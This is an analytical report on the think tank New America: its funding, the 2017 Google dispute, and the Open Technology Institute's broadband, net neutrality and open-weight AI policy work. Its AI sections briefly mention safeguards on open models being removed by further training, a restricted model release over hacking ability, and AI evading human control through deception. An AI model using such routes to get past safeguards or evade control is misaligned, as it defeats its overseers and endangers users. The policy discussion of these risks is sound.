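# New America and its technology and AI policy programs

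## What New America is, who runs it and who pays for it

New America is a think tank in Washington, D.C. A think tank employs researchers to study public problems and promote their conclusions to policymakers through reports, events, press articles, private briefings and testimony to Congress. Unlike a university or a lobbying firm, it has no students or clients to charge, so most of its money comes from gifts and grants. New America's subjects include education, family policy, elections, national security and technology. The Washington Post has called it both nonpartisan and left-leaning. It is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts, but it may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only to a limited extent.

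New America's technology staff routinely submit regulatory comments, which are written responses to government agencies that have asked the public for views on a proposed policy. In recent years, some of these comments have concerned open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run.

### Founding and leadership

Ted Halstead, Sherle Schwenninger, Michael Lind and Walter Russell Mead founded the organization in 1999 as the New America Foundation, which is still its legal name. Its tax filings list 1998 as the year of formation, probably because it was incorporated then. The journalist Bill Moyers, the television producer Norman Lear and members of the Rockefeller family were early backers, and the budget grew from about $1 million to $3 million in two years. In 2001 Halstead and Lind argued in their book *The Radical Center* that the country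 was ready to realign around centrist policies.

Halstead ran New America until 2007. Steve Coll, a former managing editor of the Washington Post, then led it until he stepped down on March 31, 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Anne-Marie Slaughter Named Next President of New America Foundation*. His successor, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was already on the board. She had been dean of Princeton's school of public and international affairs and then director of policy planning at the State Department, and she gave up her Princeton chair for emerita status to take the job, according to Princeton University's *Slaughter to lead New America Foundation* (2013).

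Slaughter was chief executive from September 2013 to June 2026 and is now a senior advisor, according to Princeton University's *Biography* of her. In April 2026 the London School of Economics named her the next dean of its School of Public Policy, a post she takes up in full in February 2027, according to LSE's *Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2026).

Paul Butler took over as interim chief executive in July 2026. He had been chief operating officer of sparks & honey, a consultancy on cultural trends, before New America hired him as president and "first-ever chief transformation officer" (New America, 2021). New America does not appear to have named a permanent successor to Slaughter.

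### Programs, and the three that disappeared

New America relaunched its brand and website in 2026, and the new site divides its work into five issue areas. The menu on *New Portrait of Computer Science Majors in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 event page, lists them as Education & Work, Democratic Futures, Global Security, Technology & Democracy, and Thriving Families. Lilian Coral is vice president of Technology & Democracy, the area most relevant to this report, according to the staff directory in New America's *Who We Are*. The best-known part of that area is the Open Technology Institute (OTI), a technology policy program founded in 2009 and directed by Prem Trivedi. OTI's fifteenth-anniversary *Impact Report* describes it as one of the Technology and Democracy programs, whose work ranges from software for public services to the influence of poorer countries on AI governance.

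In May 2025 New America listed 19 programs on its website. A year later the menu on its old site had 16. The three missing programs all dealt with technology: Public Interest Technology, Future Tense, and the Digital Impact and Governance Initiative (DIGI).

By 2024, most of New America's Public Interest Technology program consisted of the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), a group of universities that New America had brought together in 2019 to train students in technology for public benefit. PIT-UN left New America on December 31, 2024 to become independent. The network has continued since then, with its own office about a mile from New America's, and its *Registration* (2026) page advertised a summit in Los Angeles for October 2026.

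Future Tense, which publishes commentary and science fiction about new technologies, began as a partnership between New America and Arizona State University. The Future Tense website now calls it "a project of Arizona State University", so the university seems to run it alone. The university is also among New America's largest donors, and its president, Michael Crow, sat on New America's board in 2024.

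It is less clear what happened to DIGI, which built open-source software for governments and was still operating in February 2025. New America's *Building Our Digital Future in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) said that DIGI would publish the code and lessons from My File, a system for managing access to public services that was already live in New York City. By May 2026, New America no longer listed DIGI among its programs. Other New America teams may have taken over its projects, or its funding may have run out, but there is no public announcement explaining the change. As of November 2025, New America's *Former Programs* page did not include DIGI or either of the other two. It did include two earlier programs relevant to the technology work, Open Markets and the Cybersecurity Initiative. Open Markets was the antitrust team at the center of the 2017 dispute with Google, and the Cybersecurity Initiative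 housed the translation project DigiChina before that project moved to Stanford.

### The budget

New America took in about $37.2 million in 2024 and spent about $41.3 million, according to its tax return (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, held by the nonprofit data service Candid). It employed 196 people at some point during the year, though probably fewer on any one day. Pay and benefits came to $25.8 million, more than 60% of spending.

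The $4.1 million deficit followed a surplus of nearly $6 million in 2023, because contributions and grants fell by a quarter, from $44.9 million to $33.8 million, while spending barely changed. One bad year should be interpreted cautiously, since charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits to it, which makes revenue uneven. ProPublica's *New America Foundation* page, which collects the filings, lists revenue of $20.3 million in 2014, $48.3 million in 2020 and $40.2 million in 2022. New America also had $52.3 million in net assets at the end of 2024, more than a year's spending, though donors have probably already assigned some of it to particular projects.

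New America spent $32.7 million on its programs in 2024, according to the tax return held by Candid. Of that, $21.6 million went to domestic policy, mostly education and families, and $5.6 million, or 17%, went to technology policy. The $5.6 million overstates what is left for technology policy today, because it covered OTI, PIT-UN, Future Tense, DIGI and a fellowship for cybersecurity professionals.

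### Who gives, and what they give for

Contributions made up 90.8% of New America's revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica, and more than 95% in most earlier years, so the donor list covers nearly all of its income. New America's *Our Funders* page sorts the 2026 donors by size of gift. Most donors in the top band, $1 million or more, are foundations, including Gates, Ford, Hewlett, MacArthur, Open Society and Walton. Google is also in that band. The technology and communications companies and their trade groups fall into the following bands.

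| Size of gift, 2026 | Technology and communications donors |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Google |
| $250,000–$999,999 | Amazon |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Charter Communications |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Apple, Meta, Comcast, the National Cable & Telecommunications Association |
| $25,000–$49,999 | Qualcomm |
| $10,000–$24,999 | Anthropic |

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the only specialist AI developer among them, and its gift is tiny compared with New America's budget. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, is also a donor, listed in the $250,000–$999,999 band. But Longview funds work on nuclear weapons too, and New America has a project on that subject, so the listing is weak evidence that Longview funds New America's AI policy work.

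For every donor on its list, New America publishes the name and a rough amount, but not what the money is for. Google's million or more might pay for OTI, for job training, or for general expenses. The list also doesn't show what positions a donor would like New America to take. OTI's donors have sometimes had opposing interests. The Open Technology Institute's *Year in Review 2015* (2015) lists names, apparently those of its funders, that include both Comcast and Netflix, which were then on opposite sides of the fight over net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Google, Facebook and Microsoft are also listed.

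Grant records from the foundations are more informative because they state a purpose. A recipient can spend general support as it likes, but must spend a project grant on that project. Grantable's *New America Foundation* page, a compilation of tax data, lists two large gifts of general support in 2024: $4 million from Pivotal Philanthropies and $2.2 million from the Aphorism Foundation. It also lists about $1.2 million from the Annie E. Casey Foundation and $1 million from the Siemens Foundation, both for a single program on youth apprenticeships, so New America could not have spent that money on AI policy.

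The Ford Foundation has given OTI both core support, which lets the program's staff choose their topics, and funding for a specific subject. In 2021 it approved $600,000 in core support for a year's work. In 2025 it gave New America $250,000, also for a year, for work on data governance that supports an open, privacy-protective and secure internet. Specifying the subject of a grant can shift the choice of topic from the program to its funder. Ford may well have made other grants to OTI between these two, so they do not establish a trend.

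The funder can also make that choice before New America is involved. In December 2025 the Carnegie Corporation paid for a year's work on how to limit escalation after a first use of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New America* grant page says the money came through a request for proposals, which means the funder announced the problem and invited organizations to bid. MacArthur Foundation's *New America Foundation* page lists a small grant of $16,100 in 2025 for one roundtable in Chicago. A program director with salaries to cover will naturally propose work that somebody is offering to fund, and a topic with no funder tends to go unstudied. This is probably how money usually shapes a think tank's agenda. It doesn't require a donor to dictate a conclusion, and it is much harder to see than a donor's complaint about a finding.

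### The 2017 dispute over Google and Open Markets

In 2017 critics accused New America of being improperly influenced by Google, which had ties to the think tank's board as well as funding it. Eric Schmidt was both chairman of New America's board and executive chairman of Google when Slaughter's appointment was announced in 2013, according to Higher Ed Dive. He gave up the New America chair in 2016, when Reihan Salam and Jonathan Soros were appointed co-chairs (New America, 2016). The New York Times reported that Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. That averages a little over $1 million a year over eighteen years, or about 3% of New America's 2017 revenue, which was valuable support but not enough that New America needed it to survive.

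Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America team of about ten people who argued that a few companies had grown too powerful. The team included Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement on New America's website the same day, praising the decision and urging American regulators to follow it. According to Lynn, Schmidt then let Slaughter know he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the website and reappeared a few hours later.

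Within days Slaughter emailed Lynn to say that Open Markets and New America should part ways. The two sides negotiated over the summer without reaching a settlement, and the break became public on August 30, when the Times reported that New America had ousted a Google critic. Twenty-five current and former employees signed a letter saying they were concerned about funders' influence on New America's work. Lynn and his colleagues continued as an independent group, the Open Markets Institute.

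Slaughter and Google both denied that Google had lobbied for the team's removal. Slaughter said the reason was Lynn's repeated refusal to keep to New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". In her email to him, she wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but she also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

Those two phrases are hard to reconcile. If the work itself was not the problem, it is not obvious how a press statement could endanger an institution of that size, except through the reaction of donors. An email from 2016 makes that explanation more likely. Before a conference at which Open Markets planned to criticize Google, Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with the company, and asked him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others".

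However, none of the emails quoted in the press contains a request from Google to remove anyone. The claim that Schmidt complained rests on the account of Lynn, who was a party to the dispute. New America put the statement back up. It had also housed Open Markets for years while the team attacked Google and other large companies, which an organization under a donor's orders would be unlikely to do. Slaughter's complaint about collegiality may have been sincere, since a director can be both a difficult colleague and a threat to fundraising.

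The charge that Google ordered the firing is therefore unproven. There is much better evidence for a weaker charge, that New America's chief executive considered Google's funding when she dealt with a team that criticized Google, and told the team's director so in writing. That alone may trouble researchers deciding what to publish, because it gives them a reason to hold back even if no donor asks them to.

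New America now has a funding disclosure policy and publishes a list of its institutional donors. It is unclear whether the dispute changed its donor rules. The list would be little help in judging a similar accusation today, because it doesn't show which program each gift supports or what conditions came with it.

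## How the Open Technology Institute tries to change technology policy

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) began by building wireless networks with community groups. It now spends most of its time trying to change the rules for networks and platforms that other people run. Its staff file regulatory comments, go to court, help write voluntary standards for companies and supply officials with research. OTI's impact report covers all of this work. Federal records support some of the report's claims about the program's influence but suggest that others are exaggerated.

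### From community networks to policy advocacy

Sascha Meinrath founded OTI in 2009, or in 2008 according to his website. Most of the early staff were technologists, and from 2011 to 2014 they developed Commotion, software for wireless mesh networks. Routers in a mesh network pass data to one another, so a whole neighborhood can share one internet connection, and neighbors can still exchange messages if that connection fails. People set up Commotion networks in places including Red Hook, Brooklyn, and Dharamshala, India. OTI also worked with Allied Media Projects, a Detroit group, on a plan for residents to run and maintain such networks themselves.

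Work on Commotion appears to have stopped. OTI's dates for the project end in 2014, and its impact report links to an archived copy of the Commotion website. OTI names places that used the software but doesn't report how many people used it or how long the networks lasted, so it is hard to judge how much good Commotion did.

In 2014 Meinrath left to run X-Lab, a new technology venture at New America. Alan Davidson, who had set up Google's Washington policy office in 2005, succeeded him, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Announces New Leadership and Program on Technology*. Davidson later headed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that considered OTI's views on open-weight models in 2024. Kevin Bankston, who had been OTI's policy director, became its next director. He was an expert on government surveillance, which had become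 a much bigger subject after Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. Sarah Morris, the first lawyer to join OTI, took over in 2019. Prem Trivedi is now the director, though Lilian Coral, who oversees all of New America's Technology and Democracy programs, signed the 2025 impact report as "Head of the Open Technology Institute".

Advocacy was attractive because a federal rule can help everyone who pays an internet bill, not just the people served by a mesh network in Red Hook. But a later government can undo a federal policy. OTI says it was instrumental in winning the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for home internet service, and describes it as a model for future programs. The program ended on June 1, 2024, after Congress stopped funding it.

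### The broadband label

OTI's clearest success is the broadband "nutrition label", a standard box that shows the price and performance of an internet plan. OTI proposed the label in 2009, and the Benton Institute's *Does broadband need its own government "nutrition label"?* noted that OTI had already mocked up a sample. Providers described their plans in different ways, and a uniform format would let shoppers compare them.

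The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates internet providers, took up the idea six years later in its 2015 order on net neutrality. The order cited OTI's proposal, according to the Open Technology Institute's *Broadband Truth-in-Labeling* (2015), and the National Law Review's *FCC Bureaus Approve Use Broadband Service Labels* also mentions that it referred to earlier labeling proposals. The FCC did not yet have a label design, so it asked its Consumer Advisory Committee, a panel of consumer groups and industry representatives, to recommend one. OTI published an updated version of its label in August 2015, while the committee was working. The committee made its recommendation that October, and FCC staff approved it with changes on April 4, 2016.

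OTI's impact report says the FCC adopted the label, which overstates the 2016 decision. Three FCC bureaus approved the design in a staff-level notice, according to the FCC's *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2025), and providers did not have to use it. Kelley Drye's *FCC Announces Consumer Broadband Nutrition Labels* explains that providers that did use it received a "safe harbor", meaning the FCC would treat them as having met its rules on the format of disclosures.

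In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress directed the FCC to require labels "as described in" the 2016 notice. The FCC wrote detailed rules in 2022. They took effect for most providers on April 10, 2024, and for those with 100,000 or fewer lines that October. The label has to show the monthly price, whether that price is introductory, any added fees, the data allowance, and typical speeds and latency (the delay before data arrives).

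OTI's claim to have originated the idea is well supported, and the FCC and congressional records are unusually easy to follow. OTI shares credit for the result with the industry representatives on the committee that recommended the format and with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also worked on the design.

On October 28, 2025, the FCC proposed dropping six of the broadband label's requirements. Eight days earlier, OTI's Raza Panjwani and representatives of six other groups, including Consumer Reports, had met an adviser to one of the commissioners to discuss the draft proposal, according to a letter from the Open Technology Institute (2025). "It's the start of whittling away at these rules," Panjwani said in CNET's *FCC Votes to Gut Broadband 'Nutrition Labels'*. In February 2026, OTI joined Public Knowledge (2026), the City of Boston and other allies in a further filing.

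One of the six requirements concerned phone sales. Under the 2022 rules, a salesperson who could not send the label to a caller had to read all of it aloud. The FCC proposed to exempt phone calls. OTI and its allies suggested as a compromise that the salesperson convey the substance of the label without reciting it. The FCC quoted this suggestion in a footnote to its proposal.

The final order, which the FCC adopted on July 22, 2026, was close to that compromise. Salespeople may now summarize the label in their own words, but the summary must cover price, speeds, latency, data allowance, contract length and early termination fees. OTI does not deserve all the credit. To explain the change, the FCC's *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026) cites industry groups on why verbatim reading works badly, and AARP and disability organizations on why phone customers still need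 the information.

OTI's side lost ground on broadband labels. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Eases Broadband Label Rules* (2026), providers can now link to a label instead of displaying it beside the advertised plan, and they can combine fees that vary by location into a maximum amount. They no longer have to publish label data in machine-readable files or keep old labels for two years. Without those files and archives, researchers will find it harder to compare prices across providers and over time. The FCC kept the rule that labels must appear in every language in which a provider markets its service. Commissioner Anna Gomez had dissented from the 2025 proposal, but in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) she was pleased that the final order addressed many of her concerns about consumers.

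It is less certain how much the label has helped people. The CNET reporter who interviewed Panjwani, and who had covered broadband for seven years, wrote that the labels made real prices visible "overnight". But a study discussed in Community Networks' *Trump FCC Votes To Weaken Broadband ‘Nutrition Label’ Rule* found that many providers were complying poorly, and Community Networks' *Broadband 'Nutrition Labels'* found no meaningful enforcement against them. Techdirt's *The FCC’s New ‘Broadband Nutrition Label’ Doesn’t Solve The Actual Problem* (2024) raised a more basic objection when the rules took effect, which is that labels leave the providers' monopoly power untouched. A household with only one provider can learn how much it is overpaying but can't switch to another.

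### Net neutrality in court

OTI has had less success with net neutrality. Congress has never passed a net neutrality law, so the FCC has had to base its rules on the Communications Act. Title II lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, such as telephone lines, as common carriers that must serve everyone on fair terms. If broadband is an "information service", the FCC cannot impose the same duties. Most net neutrality litigation has therefore been about which category broadband belongs in.

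The FCC's 2015 order put broadband under Title II, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in full on June 14, 2016, according to the FCC. OTI says it "played a key role in drafting" the order. The FCC cited the label proposal, which is evidence that OTI influenced the disclosure section, a small part of the order. The citation does not establish that OTI shaped the core rules on how providers handle traffic.

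The first Trump administration repealed the net neutrality rules, and OTI sued to restore them. By OTI's account, it filed its brief in 2018 and argued the case before the D.C. Circuit in 2019. The court let the repeal stand, but it strengthened the right of states to pass their own rules and drew attention to the repeal's effects on public safety, an issue OTI had stressed.

In 2024 the FCC put broadband back under Title II, and industry groups challenged the decision in another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. OTI joined the case as an intervenor, an outside party that a court allows to take part, and defended the FCC. The court struck down the decision in early 2025.

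This defeat left OTI without a federal net neutrality rule after about eight years of litigation, and it will be harder to reverse than the earlier repeal. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which is how the D.C. Circuit could uphold both the Title II classification in 2016 and its repeal in 2019. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit then decided for itself that broadband is an information service under the act. An FCC that supports net neutrality can no longer count on restoring the rules by changing its interpretation, so supporters will probably need Congress or the states.

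### Standards and rankings for companies

OTI also pressures companies directly, which avoids hostile regulators but lacks the force of law. In 2018 it worked with other groups on the Santa Clara Principles, standards for how online platforms moderate content. Under the original version, platforms should publish how many posts and accounts they remove, notify the affected users, and let them appeal. The coalition later issued an expanded version, which OTI dates to 2022.

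OTI also met with platforms and published research on what more they could disclose. OTI says this work helped make "transparency reporting", the regular publication of such figures, a standard practice and "drastically" improved what companies reveal. But many other groups asked for these disclosures too, and companies had other reasons to publish them, including pressure from governments. OTI plausibly contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from these other influences.

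Ranking Digital Rights, a project that OTI's impact report includes in OTI's history, compared technology and telecommunications companies with one another. It published the first of its seven corporate indices in 2015. Its researchers checked each company's public policies against a long list of questions about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. They gave full, partial or no credit on each point and averaged the results into an overall score. When a company scores lower than a rival, its critics, investors and staff have something specific to complain about. The method's weakness is that it mostly measures what companies disclose, so a company with excellent written policies can score well and still break them.

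In 2021, OTI led a coalition of civil rights and technology groups in a joint statement to press Congress on police use of face recognition. OTI says the statement "resulted in" a House Judiciary Committee hearing and the reintroduction of a bill to pause government use of the technology. Members of Congress had already proposed the bill before the statement came out, which is a reason to doubt OTI's claim, though the statement may have helped them.

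### Placing technologists in Congress

TechCongress takes a slower approach by recruiting early- and mid-career technologists, such as engineers and computer scientists, and paying for them to spend a year working in congressional offices. It aims to give lawmakers a staff adviser who understands the technology, so they depend less on outside experts and lobbyists.

Travis Moore, who had worked for a Democratic House member for six years, founded the program. Its first two fellows started in 2016. Fellows do not always get the work they expected. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, according to QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

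TechCongress had counted 123 fellows by June 2025, 30 of whom had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. OTI gave a slightly lower count of 122 that September, and the total was 140 by February 2026. The 30 who stayed are probably the best sign that the program is useful, because congressional offices have to pay former fellows' salaries themselves. The figures do not show whether the fellows changed any laws.

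New America started TechCongress, but the program is no longer part of it. The Open Technology Institute's *Year In Review* (2017) still listed the program's 200-plus applicants among OTI's achievements for the year. An undated New America headline, *TechCongress Grows Into Independent Organization*, announced the separation. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists two $450,000 grants to a separate TechCongress Foundation, the first in 2023, so the separation had apparently happened by then. OTI's total of 122 therefore seems to include fellows whom TechCongress placed after it left, and New America can't fairly claim to have placed all of them.

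### Research for officials and the public

Much of OTI's recent work is research that it hopes someone with more power will use. For example, several outside parties cited its analysis of online age verification in briefs to the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a case about a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Australia's online safety regulator also cited the analysis. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025. OTI, which had warned about age verification, then published a brief on how to check ages with less risk to privacy by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can confirm someone is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date.

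OTI has also written a guide for governments on sharing data while protecting privacy. The office of Representative Lori Trahan cited it in a report on updating the Privacy Act of 1974, according to the Open Technology Institute's *Data Matters* (2025). OTI helped a state agency facing federal demands for residents' data, and wrote handouts for its staff. This kind of help can be useful even when Congress passes nothing, because the agency can act on it under its own authority.

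OTI made a quiz for the general public about which personal data the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, might have obtained. More than 5,400 people completed the online quiz, which took about 90 seconds, making it OTI's most popular piece of content. That is a respectable audience for a think tank, but small compared with the millions of Americans whose data OTI believed was at risk.

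## What New America argues about AI

New America's most detailed position on AI concerns open-weight models. In 2024 OTI argued that the US government should not restrict them without evidence that they make existing dangers worse. New America's staff have also defended state AI laws against a federal override and proposed ways for poorer countries to gain more influence over AI.

### The gradient of openness

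In February 2024 NTIA asked for views on powerful general-purpose models with "widely available" weights. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) replied for OTI in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*. They rejected the usual division of models into open and closed because a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others secret. They listed five parts: the code, the weights, a license that lets others use the model, information about the training data and methods, and information about likely misuse and how to prevent it.

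Developers also choose who gets access. Anyone can use ChatGPT through a website, but the public cannot download its weights. A company's warehouse-management model may be available only to its own staff. OTI placed both toward the closed end of a "gradient of openness" and put Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Mixtral at the open end. It acknowledged that even those two were hard to rank against each other.

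This is why OTI opposes special rules for "open" models. A law that imposed extra duties on them would have to define "open," and companies already use the word loosely for publicity, a practice known as openwashing. OTI would rather have one set of basic requirements for all foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks).

*Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg 2024), a longer report published that November, revised the list. It added open standards that would let people switch between models, and it grouped weights with training data under "model inputs". That grouping is odd, because training produces the weights. It also obscures a difference that matters for safety. A developer can correct misleading documentation, but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

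### The marginal risk test

OTI wants officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a released model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. An official would name a specific harm, ask how easily someone could cause it without the open model, and count only the difference the model makes. By this test, open models add little to the risk of disinformation, because a propagandist can already use Photoshop or a closed image generator such as DALL-E 3, and the cost of making the content is usually not the main obstacle to a disinformation campaign.

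The test can also count against openness. Trivedi and Meysenburg accepted evidence that people were using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make child sexual abuse material, and conceded that nobody had a decisive solution.

Another of their objections to rules based on the computing power used to train a model was that better training methods can make a model below the legal threshold as capable as an older one above it, and that a malicious developer can deliberately stay just under the threshold.

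New America pointed out that, according to Microsoft, hostile governments were already misusing ChatGPT, a closed model. The comparison with open models is weaker than it looks. Microsoft and OpenAI could detect that misuse because ChatGPT ran on company servers, and OpenAI closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the model had run on the users' own machines.

### The claimed benefits

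OTI's case for the benefits of open models relies heavily on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and change. On security, Trivedi and Meysenburg argued that outside researchers can run an open model on their own computers, simulate attacks that the provider of a closed model might forbid, and report what they find so that later versions resist those attacks. The US Defense Department has long relied on open-source software, which suggests that openness and security are compatible.

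OTI acknowledged that the analogy between models and software is imperfect. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, users install a patch because they want to be safe, but a person who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

OTI's main example of how openness can help competition is Linux, the operating-system kernel that Linus Torvalds released in 1991. Linux now underlies Android phones, Chromebooks and much of the web, uses nobody could have predicted at the time. OTI expects open models to produce similar surprises, including small models for local needs that large companies have no commercial reason to serve. But it acknowledges that a few companies would still dominate chips and cloud computing.

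Openness could also make AI more accountable. If an automated system denies someone a public benefit, that person may need to know about its data and criteria to challenge the decision. But publishing a model's code and weights does not explain why it gave a particular answer. OTI called explaining a model's answers an unsolved problem and said open models would give researchers more material for studying it.

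The research benefit has the most direct evidence. In 2024, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Apple used Mistral's open models to create synthetic training text, which let them train more accurate language models on less data and in less time. Other teams could repeat the work because the researchers described their methods and used open tools.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA published its report in July 2024 and concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", at least "at this time". It also called for more government capacity to monitor risks and judged open models by their marginal risk. OTI had asked for all of this. NTIA's main recommendations did not include OTI's proposals for common requirements on all foundation models or for a software liability regime that would protect open development.

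Despite the match, there is reason to doubt that OTI influenced NTIA, which held both ideas before OTI filed its comments. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA and had once run OTI, stressed marginal risk and a "gradient of openness" in a speech on March 22, 2024. OTI quoted the speech in the comments it filed five days later. That week, OTI and 46 other organizations and academics also wrote to the commerce secretary in support of openness. OTI's comments may still have strengthened NTIA's view.

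### The case against releasing weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sets out the main objections to releasing model weights. Developers cannot recall weights after release. Users who have the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, for example by training it further on examples of behavior it is supposed to refuse. They can also run the model where nobody is monitoring for misuse.

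These objections become stronger as models improve. A study that found little marginal risk in a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model that can do much more. The more serious problem is OTI's demand for "measurable and foreseeable harms" before the government acts. That standard is sensible for a policy that officials can reverse if they are wrong, but nobody can reverse a model's release, so clear evidence of harm may arrive too late to be of use.

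OTI's Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted the government to get better at monitoring. They opposed broad restrictions, including export controls and licensing, which they thought would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. They also noted that closed models carry many of the same risks as open ones.

In March 2024 Trivedi and Meysenburg wrote that China would not want to use open American models, because it would fear hidden flaws and lack control over them. That argument now looks weak, because by November Reuters was reporting that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama. OTI made a stronger argument that China could train its own models, which means that an American restriction would not have denied it the technology for long.

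The legal scholars Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma raise a different objection. Their paper *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026) argues that "open" versus "closed" is a false choice, because an AI system has many components and opening each one has its own benefits and drawbacks. OTI agrees that the choice is false, and its November report cited an earlier article by the same scholars. But OTI then recommended that policymakers encourage models that "maximize openness" on every dimension. If the drawbacks differ by component, it might make more sense to require openness about training data and safety tests while letting a developer withhold the weights of a dangerous model.

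Both sides can cite events from 2026. In April, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

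Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the weights. If it had published them in April, attackers would have received the model on the same day as defenders. That is strong evidence for keeping at least some models closed at first. But a delay helps only until someone else releases a comparable model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. The restricted release also let one company decide who could use the model to defend themselves, which is the kind of concentrated power that worries OTI.

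In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies found the models cheap, easy to customize and effective. The chairs called this a security risk. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

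The second proposal is close to one New America (2025) made twenty months earlier, when it urged the government to invest in American open models and promote them abroad. That advice looks sound. But the popularity of the Chinese models, which DigiChina has also studied, contradicts OTI's 2024 argument that American support for openness would isolate China because its system of government required tight control over AI. Chinese companies have since become the leading publishers of open weights. New America's later argument that the US should compete in open models does not depend on openness being a distinctively democratic way of developing AI, which it has not turned out to be.

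### Catastrophic risk

The Biden executive order that led to NTIA's study gave three examples of what could make a model "dual-use": helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. OTI wrote at length about cybersecurity, but neither its comments nor its November report discusses biological weapons or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OTI instead warned in its comments that talk of "safety" that doesn't name specific harms could become a "bogeyman".

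This is a serious gap, because waiting to observe harm makes least sense for catastrophic risks. OTI could still argue that current open models add little to these risks, but it would have to make that argument.

Other New America work comes a little closer to discussing loss of control. In 2025 New America asked the government to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, and it also proposed an international network to give early warning of technical risks. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024), by the Igarapé Institute and New America, surveyed where governments and other bodies produce policies on AI safety and alignment. New America may have written about loss of control elsewhere, but its main filings and reports on AI policy don't discuss it.

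### Federal rules and state laws

After returning to office in 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order and asked for a new AI Action Plan. New America's Technology and Democracy programs sent eight recommendations that March. They asked the government to support open models and the AI Safety Institute, and to make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. They also wanted to keep a 2024 memorandum that required federal agencies to disclose how they used AI and take precautions when it affected people's rights or safety.

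New America tailored the argument to its audience. It traced these policies to Trump's first term, when a 2020 order required agencies to use AI in ways that fostered public trust. It also argued that safety and fairness were good for business because customers at home and abroad would prefer AI they could trust. This is plausible for medicine or banking, but New America offered little evidence that it holds generally. The American companies in the House report seem to have cared more about price and performance.

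The results were mixed. The White House replaced the 2024 memorandum in April 2025 but kept public inventories of AI uses and minimum precautions for "high-impact" ones. It also dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. The AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models. New America's submission was one of more than 10,000, and Meta and other companies also wanted support for open models, so it is hard to credit New America with that part of the plan.

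The day before the plan came out, OTI and other organizations signed a rival People's AI Action Plan. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the rival plan's aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, sustainability and security for all. The rival plan noticeably emphasizes ordinary people over national competitiveness, though OTI's signature on a coalition document is weaker evidence of its views than its own filings.

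The main dispute since then has been over preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws with a national standard. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The White House tried again in March 2026 with its National Policy Framework for AI, which recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework also opposes any new federal body to regulate AI and favors existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

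OTI responded with an opinion article by one of its senior policy analysts, Sydney Saubestre (2026), titled *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*. She focused on a clause that would stop states from burdening the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". Saubestre thinks the clause is wrong to treat AI as just a faster way of doing the same thing. An applicant whom a landlord rejects after a background check can question that decision, but a landlord's software that screens thousands of people using data shaped by past discrimination can exclude a whole group without anyone noticing the pattern.

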